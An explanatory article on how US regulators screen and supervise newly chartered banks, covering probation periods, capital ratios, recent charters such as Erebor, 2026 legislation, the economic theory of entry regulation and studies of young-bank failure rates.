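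That is one reason to examine a new bank again soon after it opens. The FDIC gives the banks it supervises directly a limited examination in the first six months and a full one within the first year. It then examines them at least once a year until the end of year three. An established bank normally has a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 if it is small and in good condition. *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (Haas, Aguggia et al., 2026) reports that a new housing law raises the size limit for this longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets. This will widen the gap between how often new banks and some mid-sized established banks are examined.

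Between examinations, the regulator compares the bank's results with its plan. A bank that planned to lend to dentists but is lending to property developers needs permission, even if every loan is being repaid on time.

### From three years to seven and back

The de novo period is now three years, but in August 2009, during the financial crisis, the FDIC extended it to seven for the banks it supervises directly, which are state banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The extension covered the 8 percent capital minimum, the more frequent examinations and the need for approval before a material change to the business plan.

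The FDIC's main reason was the age at which banks had failed. Banks less than seven years old made up a disproportionate share of the failures in 2008 and 2009, and most of them failed between their fourth and seventh years, after the extra conditions had expired. The agency also found that many of the troubled banks had grown rapidly, relied on unstable funding or departed from their approved plans.

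Losses on loans can easily take more than three years to appear. A developer who borrows to build houses may pay only interest at first, often out of the loan itself, and run into trouble only when the houses are finished and don't sell. If the bank is also growing fast, most of its loans are too new to have gone bad, so it can look healthy throughout a three-year probation.

In April 2016, the FDIC shortened the period from seven years back to three. It cited changed conditions since the crisis and said its supervision had become stronger and more forward-looking. It also wanted to encourage new banks, which had almost stopped forming. These are reasonable arguments for a shorter period, but they don't address the point about the timing of failures. They depend on examiners spotting in year two or three what their predecessors had missed. Few banks opened under the seven-year rule, so its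 effects are hard to measure.

### How a capital ratio limits growth

A minimum leverage ratio limits a bank's assets to its capital divided by that ratio. OpenReserve must start with at least $210 million in capital and keep its leverage ratio at or above 12 percent. If it raises exactly $210 million, its assets can't exceed $1.75 billion before any losses. VALT's $25 million in capital and 9 percent minimum allow about $278 million in assets.

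VALT's limit is tight for a business bank. It aims to serve companies with annual sales of $2 million to $10 million, according to The Paypers. If it lent $200 million of its assets in loans averaging $500,000, it would have only 400 borrowers.

Losses lower the limit, because they come out of capital. The table shows what happens if each bank loses a tenth of its starting capital:

| | OpenReserve | VALT |
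|---|---|---|
| Starting capital ($ million) | 210 | 25 |
| Required ratio | 12% | 9% |
| Most assets allowed ($ million) | 1,750 | 278 |
| Capital after the loss ($ million) | 189 | 22.5 |
| Most assets allowed after the loss ($ million) | 1,575 | 250 |

Each dollar that OpenReserve loses reduces its limit by about $8.33. The figure for VALT is about $11.11 because its required ratio is lower, so each dollar of capital supports more assets.

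A sensible bank stays well below its limit, because a loss is harder to recover from when the bank is already there. If OpenReserve were at its limit of $1.75 billion in assets and wrote off $21 million in bad loans, its assets would fall to $1.729 billion and its ratio to about 10.9 percent. To get back to 12 percent, it would have to shrink by another $154 million or raise $21 million from investors just after losing the same amount.

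Profits raise the limit slowly. Suppose OpenReserve earns 1 percent a year on assets of $1.75 billion and keeps all of it. The $17.5 million in profit supports about $146 million in new assets, so the bank can grow by about 8 percent a year without new investors. At a required ratio of 5 percent, the same return would allow 20 percent growth. But most new banks lose money at first, and their limit falls until they become profitable or raise more capital.

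The leverage ratio is an imperfect limit on growth. It doesn't distinguish between safe and risky assets, so a bank that holds only government bonds faces the same limit as one that holds only loans to start-ups. That is partly why regulators also restrict deviations from the business plan. The ratio also uses average assets over a quarter, so it may not immediately reflect the full effect of very rapid growth.

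A ratio also does little to slow a bank whose investors keep supplying money. OpenReserve had raised a $25 million seed round led by the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Block's *Andreessen Horowitz-backed OpenReserve secures preliminary OCC approval for national bank charter* (2026). It needs more than eight times as much to open, which is a serious test of investors' interest. But if it raises that money easily, it might also easily raise the capital for rapid growth. A capital requirement may therefore restrain growth least during a boom, when a regulator most wants firms to slow down.

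### Erebor, from approval to opening

Erebor, based in Columbus, Ohio, was the first new national bank to open under the current leadership of the OCC. Technology billionaire Palmer Luckey founded the bank, which caters to start-ups and wealthy individuals in fields such as crypto, AI and defence. The OCC (2025) granted it preliminary conditional approval on 15 October 2025 and presented the decision as proof that it had no blanket objection to banks dealing in digital assets.

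The OCC's *Application to Charter Erebor Bank, National Association, Columbus, Ohio (Proposed)* (2025) required a 12 percent leverage ratio for three years. It also said that changing the limits that kept the bank's balance sheet highly liquid would be a deviation from the plan. Erebor therefore couldn't move heavily into long-term loans without asking first, even if it had plenty of capital. A young bank with customers concentrated in one industry has good reason to hold liquid assets, since those customers may all need their deposits at the same time.

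The capital arrangement was unusual. The founders received stock worth $100 in total as payment for their services, and almost all of the capital was to come from investors under a binding commitment. Erebor's parent company was to merge into the bank, so the bank would have no holding company to support it.

The FDIC approved deposit insurance on 16 December, with conditions of its own. The FDIC's *Application for Federal Deposit Insurance* set the minimum starting capital at $276 million, enough to support $2.3 billion in assets at a 12 percent capital ratio. The FDIC also relied on a capital call agreement, which lets the bank demand more money from its backers. If Erebor's capital ratio falls below its regulator's minimum, it must demand the money within three business days. It can't change or end the agreement without the regulator's consent.

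This is faster than looking for new investors during a crisis, but it depends on the backers still having the money. A technology slump could hurt Erebor's borrowers and investors at the same time. The agreement also has a maximum amount, which the FDIC redacted from the public version of its order.

The FDIC also set conditions on Erebor's technology. Erebor had built its own core processing system, the software that records accounts and transactions, and an independent party had to validate it before the bank opened. Erebor also had to be able to stop all transactions at the cutoff time the FDIC would set if the bank failed. Otherwise, money could keep moving while officials worked out how much each depositor was owed.

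Erebor received its charter in early February 2026, less than four months after the OCC's first decision. It opened on 8 February with $635 million in capital, according to Banking Dive. That was more than twice the FDIC's minimum and allowed for about $5.3 billion in assets.

### Section 908: easier terms for new community banks

Congress has since relaxed some of these conditions for smaller banks. Section 908 of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on 11 July 2026, creates a pilot programme for community banks that have less than $10 billion in assets and receive their charters between 2026 and 2028. According to Haas and colleagues, qualifying banks get two years to phase in capital standards and can depart from their business plans during that time with regulators' approval. The law also requires studies of the pilot's effects and of why so few new banks have formed.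 Section 907 requires regulators to simplify the application process and assign each applicant a caseworker.

Haas and colleagues say these provisions take effect on 7 January 2027, and they expect agencies to replace existing rules over time. The pilot would change little if the phase-in applies only to general capital rules, because the OCC could still require 9 or 12 percent as a condition of approving a particular bank. If the phase-in overrides such conditions, regulators will lose one of their main tools for slowing a risky new bank.

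Even then, a lower ratio might not help much in the first two years, because a new bank starts with all its capital and almost no deposits. If VALT had $50 million in assets after a few months, its $25 million in capital would give it a ratio close to 50 percent, far above any minimum. The ratio usually starts to matter after the bank has grown. The early burden on founders is having to raise the whole $25 million before opening. Letting them raise it in stages would help, but the bank would then have less money to cover its early losses.

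The provision on business plans may be more useful. Banks can already ask to deviate from their plans, but the OCC's letters set no deadline for its answer. Section 908 includes a 180-day period, apparently for regulators to decide on a request. Six months is a long wait for a young company that wants to change a product, but a known deadline would let it plan ahead.

### What H.R. 6955 would change

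A separate bill, H.R. 6955, would expand the pilot but has not become law. The House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026), published in July, would cut the 180-day period to 90 days and remove the 2028 cutoff, so banks chartered later could also qualify.

The House Rules Committee's *Comparative Print* shows that earlier versions of the bill went further. The bill originally gave all new banks three years to phase in capital requirements, without the pilot's size limit. It also gave regulators only 30 days to decide on a change to a business plan, and requests would have been approved automatically if they missed the deadline. That would have protected banks from indefinite delay, but an overworked agency could have let a dangerous change through unreviewed. The July text drops both provisions.

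The July text would also require agencies to report annually on applications for charters and deposit insurance. The reports would give the number of applications approved, denied, returned and withdrawn, how long approvals took, and, where practicable, common reasons for denials and withdrawals. They would show how selective the process is much better than the published denials do.

The bill would make the pilot permanent unless regulators jointly found, between 1 January and 30 June 2031, that it had seriously harmed the safety and soundness of the banks in it. That deadline may be too early. A bank that opened in January 2026 would be about five years old, but one that opened in December 2028 would be little more than two. Most of the young banks that failed in 2008 and 2009 were in their fourth to seventh years, so many of the pilot's failures might come after it.

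## The economic theory of screening entrants and watching young firms

Most businesses can open without convincing an official that their plan is sound, and anyone they hurt can sue. Bank founders must satisfy a regulator before opening and for several years afterwards, even if they have harmed no one. Economists have studied when this earlier intervention is worthwhile, and some suspect it mainly helps firms already in the market.

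### Lawsuits or permission

The threat of a lawsuit gives a firm a reason to be careful and lets the firm, which often knows its own risks best, decide how careful to be. But the threat is weak if victims are unlikely to sue or the firm couldn't pay for the harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compared this threat with a safety standard that every firm must meet before it may operate.

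In Shavell's model, a firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The best outcome for society is the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

Now suppose the firm has assets y, and its victims sue with probability q. The firm can't pay out more than it owns, so it minimises its own expected cost instead:

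x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

If q is less than 1, or y is less than h, the firm bears only part of the expected harm and spends too little on care.

In Shavell's numerical example, each extra dollar of care cuts the probability of an accident by nearly 10 percent, and firms differ in how much harm they would cause, from $10,000 to $100,000. Take the most dangerous firm. If it has $60,000 in assets and its victims sue half the time, it expects an accident to cost it only $30,000. The results are:

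| Situation | Spending on care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $92 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lawsuits only | $80 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Required standard | $86 | 1 in 5,500 |

The regulator in the model can't tell which firms are the most dangerous, so it sets the same standard for everyone, at the level that suits the average firm. That standard is too low for this firm and too high for the safest one, which would ideally spend only about $69.

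Which method works better depends on a firm's assets and the chance of a lawsuit. Shavell found that the standard did better with assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, while lawsuits did better with $70,000 and 65 percent. Using both is often better still, because firms that could be made to pay have a reason to exceed the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit, the best minimum drops to $70.

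Shavell also considered risks that the regulator understands better than firms do. Firms that underestimate such a risk take too little care, even when they could pay for the harm. A regulator that has watched many firms fail may well know about the risk before a first-time founder does.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, also considers administrative cost, which tends to favour lawsuits over regulation because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must also check firms that would never have caused one.

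The model helps explain why regulators care about a new firm's capital. A capital requirement raises y, so the owners have more to lose and the threat of a lawsuit becomes more effective. But Shavell treats care as something any firm can buy. He doesn't consider incompetent or dishonest managers. To keep them out, a regulator has to judge the applicants themselves.

### Approval as learning

A regulator judging an applicant can decide now or wait for more evidence. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled this choice mainly for new medicines, but he also applies the model to licences and permits. His regulator wants to protect its reputation for safety, and it watches test results arrive over time that depend partly on the product's true danger and partly on chance.

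More results make the estimate of danger more precise, but with diminishing returns. Let s be the regulator's uncertainty at the start, measured as a variance, and let σ² measure how noisy the results are. After t years, the remaining uncertainty is:

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

If s and σ² are both 100, the uncertainty falls from 100 to 50 after one year, 33 after two and 25 after three. The first year of waiting removes 50 points and the third removes only about 8. Throughout the wait, customers go without the product and the firm earns nothing from it.

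In Carpenter's model, the regulator approves a product once its estimated danger is low enough that more evidence isn't worth the delay. The regulator is stricter at first, when it still has a lot to learn by waiting, so it may reasonably hold back a product whose expected benefits already exceed its expected dangers.

This result depends on the assumption that the regulator can't undo an approval, because withdrawing a harmful product wouldn't restore the regulator's reputation. All the useful learning therefore has to happen before approval. That describes drug trials better than new banks, since examiners can't judge a bank's lending until it opens.

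Probation lets the regulator learn from the firm's actual business. It also limits the harm from a mistaken approval if the regulator can restrict the firm early enough. Both are reasons to approve sooner, but only if the regulator is willing to act on what it later finds.

Approval may also matter to customers who can't judge a firm themselves. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examined whether approval regulation affects how much confidence consumers have in a product. If it does, a careless approval could do more harm than having no approval system, because customers would trust a firm that nobody had properly checked.

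### How many unfit firms get through

Any review can make two kinds of mistake. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call approving something bad a Type I error and refusing or delaying something good a Type II error. Both can do great harm. Carpenter and Ting cite a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who linked the painkiller Vioxx, which the agency had approved, to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. They also cite a critic's estimate that late approval of a heart drug caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, although they know of no study that has confirmed it.

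The second kind of mistake is harder to notice. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, from a website critical of the agency, argues that such errors don't naturally correct themselves. The same is true of firms. A failed bank leaves debts and angry customers, but there are no accounts to show what a good bank would have achieved if it had opened.

Invented figures can illustrate the two mistakes, refusing fit firms and admitting unfit ones. Suppose 100 firms apply and 10 are unfit. The regulator refuses 70 percent of the unfit firms and 10 percent of the fit ones. It therefore refuses 16 firms, of which 9 are fit, and admits 84, of which 3 are unfit. Examiners then visit the admitted firms twice and catch half of the remaining unfit firms each time, which leaves an expected 0.75 unfit firms.

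The table compares this with a less accurate review, which refuses 40 percent of the unfit firms and 20 percent of the fit ones, and with no review at all:

| | Accurate review | Less accurate review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit firms refused | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Fit firms refused | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Firms admitted | 84 | 78 | 100 |
| Unfit firms among them | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Unfit after one examination | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
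| Unfit after two examinations | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Even the accurate review refuses more fit firms than unfit ones, because there are so many more fit applicants. If only 2 of the 100 applicants were unfit, it would refuse 7 fit firms for every unfit one. With 10 unfit applicants, the accurate review is worthwhile on its own if keeping out an unfit firm is worth at least 1.3 times as much as admitting a fit one. The threshold for the less accurate review is 4.5 times.

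Two examinations without any review leave 2.5 unfit firms, slightly fewer than the 3 that get through the accurate review alone. But if examiners wrongly shut down 5 percent of fit firms at each visit, two visits close about 8 of the 81 fit firms that passed the accurate review. Unfit firms can also operate until examiners catch them.

The figure of 0.75 also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a firm that fooled the first examiner is no more likely than any other unfit firm to fool the second. Suppose instead that half of the unfit firms have a flaw that examiners always find, and the other half have one they never find. Each examination still catches half of the unfit firms on its own, but the second catches none that the first missed, and 1.5 unfit firms remain. The initial review and the first examination can overlap in the same way, since the firms that pass the review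 may be the ones best at hiding their problems. Using different staff, methods and records for each check makes independence more plausible.

How a regulator combines checks also affects which errors it makes. As Carpenter and Ting explain, adding successive steps before a decision reduces mistaken approvals but increases mistaken refusals. Using several independent reviewers in parallel has the opposite effect.

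A regulator's strictness also affects who applies. In Carpenter and Ting's model, firms know more about their products than the regulator does, and they decide whether to apply partly by predicting its response. A strict regulator deters the worst applicants, but it can't reliably screen out those just below its standard. A high approval rate could therefore mean either that the review is lax or that it has deterred most of the firms it would have refused.

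### Why growth affects the length of probation

A firm that doubles in size every six months is 4 times its opening size after one year, 16 times after two and 64 times after three. A firm growing at 20 percent a year would need almost 23 years to grow 64-fold. A three-year probation would therefore cover far more change at the first firm than at the second.

By the end of the third year, three-quarters of the fast-growing firm's business is less than a year old, and the firm earned its good record from the first two years when it was much smaller. Carpenter assumes that a product's true danger stays the same while the regulator learns about it. But a fast-growing firm keeps adding staff, customers and products, so its danger may change and old evidence about it may become less useful.

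Growth also makes late discovery more expensive. Return to the 3 unfit firms that passed the accurate review, and suppose examiners visit after one year and again after two. They close the firms they catch, and the rest collapse after three years. Suppose too that the damage is proportional to a firm's size when it closes or collapses, with its opening size counted as 1:

| Outcome | Expected number of firms | Total damage if firms double every six months | Total damage if firms double every year |
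|---|---|---|---|
| Caught after one year | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Caught after two years | 0.75 | 12 | 3 |
| Missed, then collapses | 0.75 | 48 | 6 |
| **Total** | **3** | **66** | **12** |

With fast growth, most of the damage comes from the firms that both examinations miss. An equally effective third examination after two and a half years would reduce total damage from 66 to 54. Halving the pace of growth would reduce it to 12. But a growth limit would also hold back the 81 fit firms, each of which would be 8 times its opening size after three years instead of 64. The limit makes sense only if the damage it prevents from unfit firms outweighs that loss.

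A regulator could instead tie examinations to size. If examiners visited every time a firm doubled, they would see the fast-growing firm six times in three years and the one growing at 20 percent about once every four years. The regulator could also keep extra conditions in place until a firm had operated safely at a certain size. Some firms might then stay just below a size threshold to avoid a visit.

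### Do entry rules protect existing firms?

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Coglianese writes in *Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler thought firms would generally rather have barriers against competitors than subsidies, because they usually have to share a subsidy with newcomers. For example, universities that lobby for more research money then have to compete with other universities for it. A rule that makes truckers get approval before serving a new route doesn't have this drawback for the companies already on that route.

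Banking was an early test case. Sam Peltzman, one of Stigler's doctoral students, wrote his thesis on how federal deposit insurance affected the founding of new banks. He recalls in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) that a new bank effectively couldn't open without this insurance. His *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) later turned Stigler's argument into a formal model in which the costs of politics limit how much the winning group can gain. Peltzman now considers Stigler's idea of a captured regulator overstated, though highly provocative.

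The official purpose of limiting entry was different. *Entry into U.S. Banking Markets* quotes a 1965 article by Peltzman that describes the restrictions as insurance against a high rate of bank failure. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both imply fewer new banks and less competition for existing ones. The OCC's refusal of Wise, for instance, fits either explanation, since it also suited the small banks that had opposed the application.

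Carpenter's model shows that even a neutral regulator may favour established firms, so inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, as Stigler advised, can mislead. The regulator knows more about a firm that has applied many times, so it needs less new evidence to reach a decision. A familiar firm with a somewhat poor safety record can therefore get approval faster than an unknown one. The first product of its kind may also win approval sooner because customers have no alternative and press for a decision. Delay hurts a small firm more because it has less money to cover its expenses while it waits.

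Claims of capture therefore need more evidence than a list of winners. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* discusses a book edited by Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who complain that most such claims come without any rigorous attempt at proof. Carpenter suggests several ways to separate the explanations:

| What to check | If the regulator protects incumbents | If the regulator is learning |
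|---|---|---|
| Large firms' advantage, after accounting for past applications | It remains | It shrinks or disappears |
| A firm's safety reputation | It has no clear effect | It strongly affects decisions |
| Whose political organisation explains the advantage of early entrants | Producers' | Customers' |

Carpenter and Ting's drug data offer some support for the learning account. Among larger firms' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced firms were less likely to be withdrawn later by a developed country. The opposite would be more likely if the FDA had simply let big companies' bad drugs through. For drugs with short development times, the estimates pointed the other way, but few were statistically clear.

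Researchers can also test a review by studying what happens when it becomes stricter. If the stricter review keeps out weak firms, those it admits should fail less often than similar firms admitted earlier. If it only protects incumbents, their profits should rise without any improvement in the quality of new firms. But lower failure rates alone wouldn't show that the review keeps out weak firms, because less competition also makes new firms more likely to survive. Researchers would need to compare firms that entered under different rules but faced similar competition.

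## How young banks have fared: failure studies, a rule change and post-mortems

Only rough versions of that comparison exist for banks. Economists have followed large groups of new banks to see how many failed and at what age. They have also studied why so few banks opened after 2009, when the FDIC lengthened probation for new banks, and what failed young banks' accounts looked like in the years before they failed.

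### Failure by age in the 1980s

DeYoung (2000), in *For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?*, followed 1,664 commercial banks that opened in the United States from 1980 through 1985, shortly before a wave of bank failures that peaked in 1988 and 1989. He compared them with 2,047 small banks in the same local markets that were at least 20 years old, and tracked each group for about 14 years:

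| Outcome | New banks | Established banks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 23% | 8% |
| Bought by another bank | 46% | 39% |
| Still operating | 31% | 52% |

DeYoung counted a bank as failed if regulators declared it insolvent or had to rescue it, or if another bank bought it soon after its capital fell below 1 percent of its assets. The new banks failed almost three times as often as the established ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the new banks, because he included only established banks with capital of at least 6 percent of assets, and a bank that has lasted 20 years has already survived some bad times. But the difference is probably too large for this to explain.

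The timing of the failures matters more for the design of a probation. DeYoung estimated what share of each group would ever fail, and how long the failing banks would last. He put the share at 27 to 30 percent for new banks and about 11 percent for established ones. Among the banks that do fail, the share still open after t quarters is:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (λt)^p)

Here λ sets how soon the typical failure comes, and p sets how closely the failures cluster around that time. DeYoung found that half of the failing new banks would fail within 27.4 quarters, so λ is 1/27.4. A quarter of them would fail within 21.7 quarters, which makes p about 4.7. After three years, or 12 quarters, S(t) is about 0.98, so about 2 percent of the eventual failures have happened. If 28 percent of new banks eventually fail, about 0.6 percent of all new banks have failed by then.

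The same calculation gives these results for other periods, counted from opening for the new banks and from the start of the study for the others:

| Years | New banks that have failed | Established banks that have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 4% |
| 7 | 15% | 6% |
| 10 | 24% | 8% |

These figures are somewhat higher than the actual failure rates because they don't account for the chance that someone buys a bank before it can fail. They imply that a three-year probation would have ended before about 98 percent of the new banks' failures, and a seven-year probation before about half.

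The delay reflects the different speeds at which parts of a new bank's finances mature. Its bad loans rise to the level of established banks after three or four years, and its capital ratio falls to that of established banks within three to five, but its profits typically lag for a decade or more. By about its fifth year, it has roughly the same capital ratio and level of bad loans as an established bank, but earns less to cover loan losses.

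A young bank's risk of failure depends on the economy as well as its age. The youngest banks in the study, which opened in 1984 and 1985, had the highest estimated risk when failures peaked. Those that opened in 1980 and 1981 were around seven years old by then, and their risk was close to that of established banks. A new bank can therefore have an easy probation simply because it opened early in a boom.

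DeYoung also tested whether a new bank's condition at the end of its first year predicted failure. Smaller banks and those with less capital, lower profits, more bad loans or a larger share of assets in loans were more likely to fail. Capital at that point didn't predict failure among established banks. DeYoung took this as support for requiring extra capital from new banks, though founders who can raise more money may also be better bankers.

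State laws that barred anyone from buying a young bank were meant to keep speculators out, but they were also linked to more failures, apparently because weak banks couldn't find a buyer to rescue them.

### The banks founded from 2000 to 2008

A later group of new banks faced the 2008 financial crisis. *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom, 2016) covers 1,042 community banks founded from 2000 through 2008. By September 2014, 133 of them, or 12.8 percent, had failed, compared with 4.9 percent of a group of small metropolitan banks more than 15 years old.

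Location may explain part of the gap. Lee and Yom didn't match the two groups by local market, as DeYoung had. Founders favoured fast-growing counties, including many where existing banks already lent heavily to builders. The results varied widely by state:

| State | Banks founded 2000–2008 | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 112 | 42 | 38% |
| Florida | 118 | 23 | 19% |
| California | 123 | 8 | 7% |

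All of these banks needed deposit insurance from the same federal agency, so local property markets probably explain much of the difference. State regulators may also have applied different standards.

The median new bank's assets grew by 169 to 246 percent in its first year of operation, depending on the year it was founded, compared with about 4 to 7 percent a year at established banks. Deposits from regular local customers didn't grow fast enough to fund this expansion, so new banks made up the difference with large time deposits and borrowed money, which Lee and Yom call non-core funds. This money can leave quickly if another bank offers a slightly better rate.

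Failed banks relied more on non-core funds than survivors did. They also held more brokered deposits, which middlemen collect and place with banks, and more construction and development loans. In Lee and Yom's statistical model, non-core funding raised the risk of failure, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they added the types of loans each bank held. Construction and development loans were then the only type clearly linked to failure. Unstable funding may have mattered partly because it funded these risky loans.

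Neither study shows that fast growth alone makes a young bank fail. First-year growth was not a significant predictor in DeYoung's model. Lee and Yom found that failed banks grew more slowly on average than survivors, perhaps because the average included years when they were already in trouble. Fast growth seems to hurt banks indirectly, by thinning their capital and adding untested loans. A regulator that watched only the growth rate might restrict many sound banks and miss some dangerous ones.

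The 133 failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $8.9 billion, less than the failure of one large lender, IndyMac. The average cost was about $67 million, or 31 percent of the average failed bank's $216 million in assets. The young banks accounted for 27 percent of all bank failures from 2008 to 2015 but only 14.3 percent of the cost.

Lee and Yom compare this cost with the value of the banks that survived. In September 2015, 634 were still operating, with $214 billion in loans. Spread over all 1,042 new banks, the cost of the failures comes to about $8.5 million per bank. These figures don't show whether regulators approved too many banks, because other lenders might have made some of the same loans.

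### Why these studies can't measure screening

Both studies covered only banks that regulators had allowed to open, so the failure rates are little evidence of how rejected applicants would have fared.

Suppose that regulators had turned away another 200 groups of founders from 2000 to 2008. This number is invented, as are the failure rates in the first and last rows:

| Failure rate if the 200 had opened | Failures prevented | Sound banks kept out |
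|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 12.8%, the same as the approved banks | 26 | 174 |
| 40% | 80 | 120 |

In all three cases, 133 of the 1,042 approved banks would have failed. But in the first case the regulators chose worse than chance, and in the last they kept out many weak banks. The failure rate among approved banks therefore doesn't show whether the review worked.

DeYoung came closest to testing how strict a review should be. In the 1980s, the OCC generally let the market decide whether a town could support another bank, while many states rejected founders if they thought existing banks already met local needs. DeYoung found no significant difference between the failure rates of new national and state banks after accounting for their other characteristics, so the stricter test doesn't seem to have produced safer banks. But the states were judging whether a community needed another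 bank, not whether the founders had a sound plan and competent managers, so the result is stronger evidence against protecting existing banks from competition than against checking the quality of applicants.

### How long a new bank stays different

Before the crisis, the FDIC already had reason to doubt that three years of probation was enough. Yom (2005), in *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis*, reports that the agency counted banks as young for up to eight years when it monitored them off-site. It did so because DeYoung and others had found that new banks took more than three years to mature. But the FDIC didn't lengthen the probation until 2009, after many young banks were already in trouble.

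The Federal Reserve had its own probation period, which was five years long until 2020. From 2009 to 2016, the length of a bank's probation therefore depended partly on which agency supervised it, but too few banks opened in those years for a useful comparison.

In *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson used banks' financial data from 1995 to 2018 to build a model that estimates from a bank's finances how likely it is to be no more than three years old. Nearly all banks in their second year looked new. In the third year, the median bank had a 60 percent probability of being new, and the middle half ranged from 22 to 93 percent. After three years, most banks looked established, so Jones and colleagues concluded that the three-year period is probably appropriate.

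This seems to conflict with DeYoung's results because the two studies measure different things. Jones and colleagues tested whether a young bank's finances look like those of an established bank, and DeYoung tested whether it fails. A new bank starts to look ordinary once its capital ratio has fallen and its growth has slowed. In DeYoung's data, its risk of failure reaches and then passes that of established banks at about the same time, so resembling an established bank is a poor reason to end probation.

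Jones and colleagues also found that some banks matured early and others late, and suggested that regulators consider performance as well as age. That would release some sound banks sooner, but it could also release a reckless bank before its bad loans showed up.

### Why so few banks opened after 2009

A longer probation might protect the insurance fund but discourage people from founding banks. The number of new banks collapsed after the FDIC extended the period, but the economy was also weak, interest rates were close to zero, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of financial rules, in 2010.

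Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tried to separate these causes. They modelled whether new banks opened in each US county in each year. Their model uses the federal funds rate, a short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers, along with local conditions such as population, income and unemployment. A separate term captures anything else that changed across the country from 2010 onwards, including the new rules. The model's predictions show how the two sets of causes compare:

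| Assumptions | Predicted new banks in a year |
|---|---|
| Economy of 2006, no change from 2010 | 136 |
| Economy of 2013, no change from 2010 | 34 |
| Economy of 2006, with the change from 2010 | 9 |

The weaker economy and lower interest rates alone would have cut the number of new banks by 75 percent, and the other changes alone by 94 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because a founder can have several reasons not to open a bank.

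Imagine 100 people who would have founded banks in 2006. The weak economy puts off 75 of them. The other changes then put off 94 percent of the remaining 25, which leaves one or two. In the opposite order, the other changes put off 94 people and the economy puts off four or five of the remaining six. The final number is the same, but each cause's share of the blame depends on which is counted first.

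The 94 percent also includes effects other than regulation. Founders may have become more afraid of risk after the crisis, or near-zero interest rates may have had a stronger effect than the model assumed. Adams and Gramlich concluded that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to 93 percent of the fall.

They also found that established banks sharply reduced their expansion into new local markets. The FDIC's seven-year rule didn't apply to those banks, so it can't explain why they cut back. The rule is therefore less likely to be the main reason for the lack of new banks, though it may still have put off some founders.

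The FDIC's *De Novo Banks* (2016) predicted that, if the model from this research was accurate, new banks would become more common as interest rates returned to normal. By July 2023 the Federal Reserve's target rate was above 5 percent, but only nine new banks received charters that year.

Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) offer another explanation in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*. They studied the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 and found that technology, measured by business investment in information technology, had the largest effect. Online banking lets large banks reach customers far from their branches, so new local banks have an advantage in fewer places. In their model, a typical increase in technology investment (one standard deviation) reduces the number of new banks from 182 a year to 94.

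Their explanation fits the weak recovery better, but the evidence for it isn't conclusive. The study has only 64 yearly observations. Technology investment has also grown over the long run, so its apparent effect could reflect other long-term changes in banking. Their main measure of regulation is crude because it counts the pages of the *Federal Register*, which publishes federal rules for the entire economy.

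Jones and colleagues expect deregulation alone to produce few new banks. They estimated the effect of a large cut in both general regulation and the capital required to open a bank, under 2023 conditions. The article's main analysis puts the increase at 13 banks a year, but its conclusion puts it at five or six. Even the higher figure would leave the total far below the 130 or so banks that opened each year before 2010.

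Regulators' attitudes may also have mattered, and neither model measures them directly. According to the law firm Vedder Price's *De Novo Bank Formation*, the FDIC became hesitant to approve new banks after critics publicly blamed it for approving so many that later failed. Carpenter's theory of a regulator protecting its reputation would predict this. Jonathan Gould, the current head of the OCC, said in the OCC's August 2026 release that regulators had signalled for more than a decade that new applicants "need not apply". Gould has an interest in contrasting himself with his predecessors, and a law firm that advises founders may share their frustration. But if founders did believe that applying was hopeless, shortening the formal probation would have done little to change their minds.

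### What the OCC's application counts show

The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), a fact sheet published with that release, lists applications and approvals for every year since 1990. Added up by period, they come to:

| Period | Applications | Approvals | Approvals per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 813 | 695 | 85 |
| 2000–2009 | 445 | 343 | 77 |
| 2011–2024 | 48 | 25 | 52 |
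| January 2025 to 5 August 2026 | 40 | 21 | 53 |

The table leaves out 2010, when the OCC received 15 applications and approved nine.

The news release says that the OCC received an average of fewer than four applications a year "from 2011 through 2014", but "2014" is almost certainly a misprint for 2024. The fact sheet shows only three applications in those four years, while the 48 applications from 2011 through 2024 average about 3.4 a year.

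The seven-year rule didn't apply to national banks, yet applications for national charters fell from 42 in 2008 to one in 2011. The FDIC restored the three-year period in 2016, but the OCC received only one application that year and two the next. Something broader than the length of the FDIC's probation was keeping founders away, although national banks that wanted insured deposits still needed approval from a hesitant FDIC.

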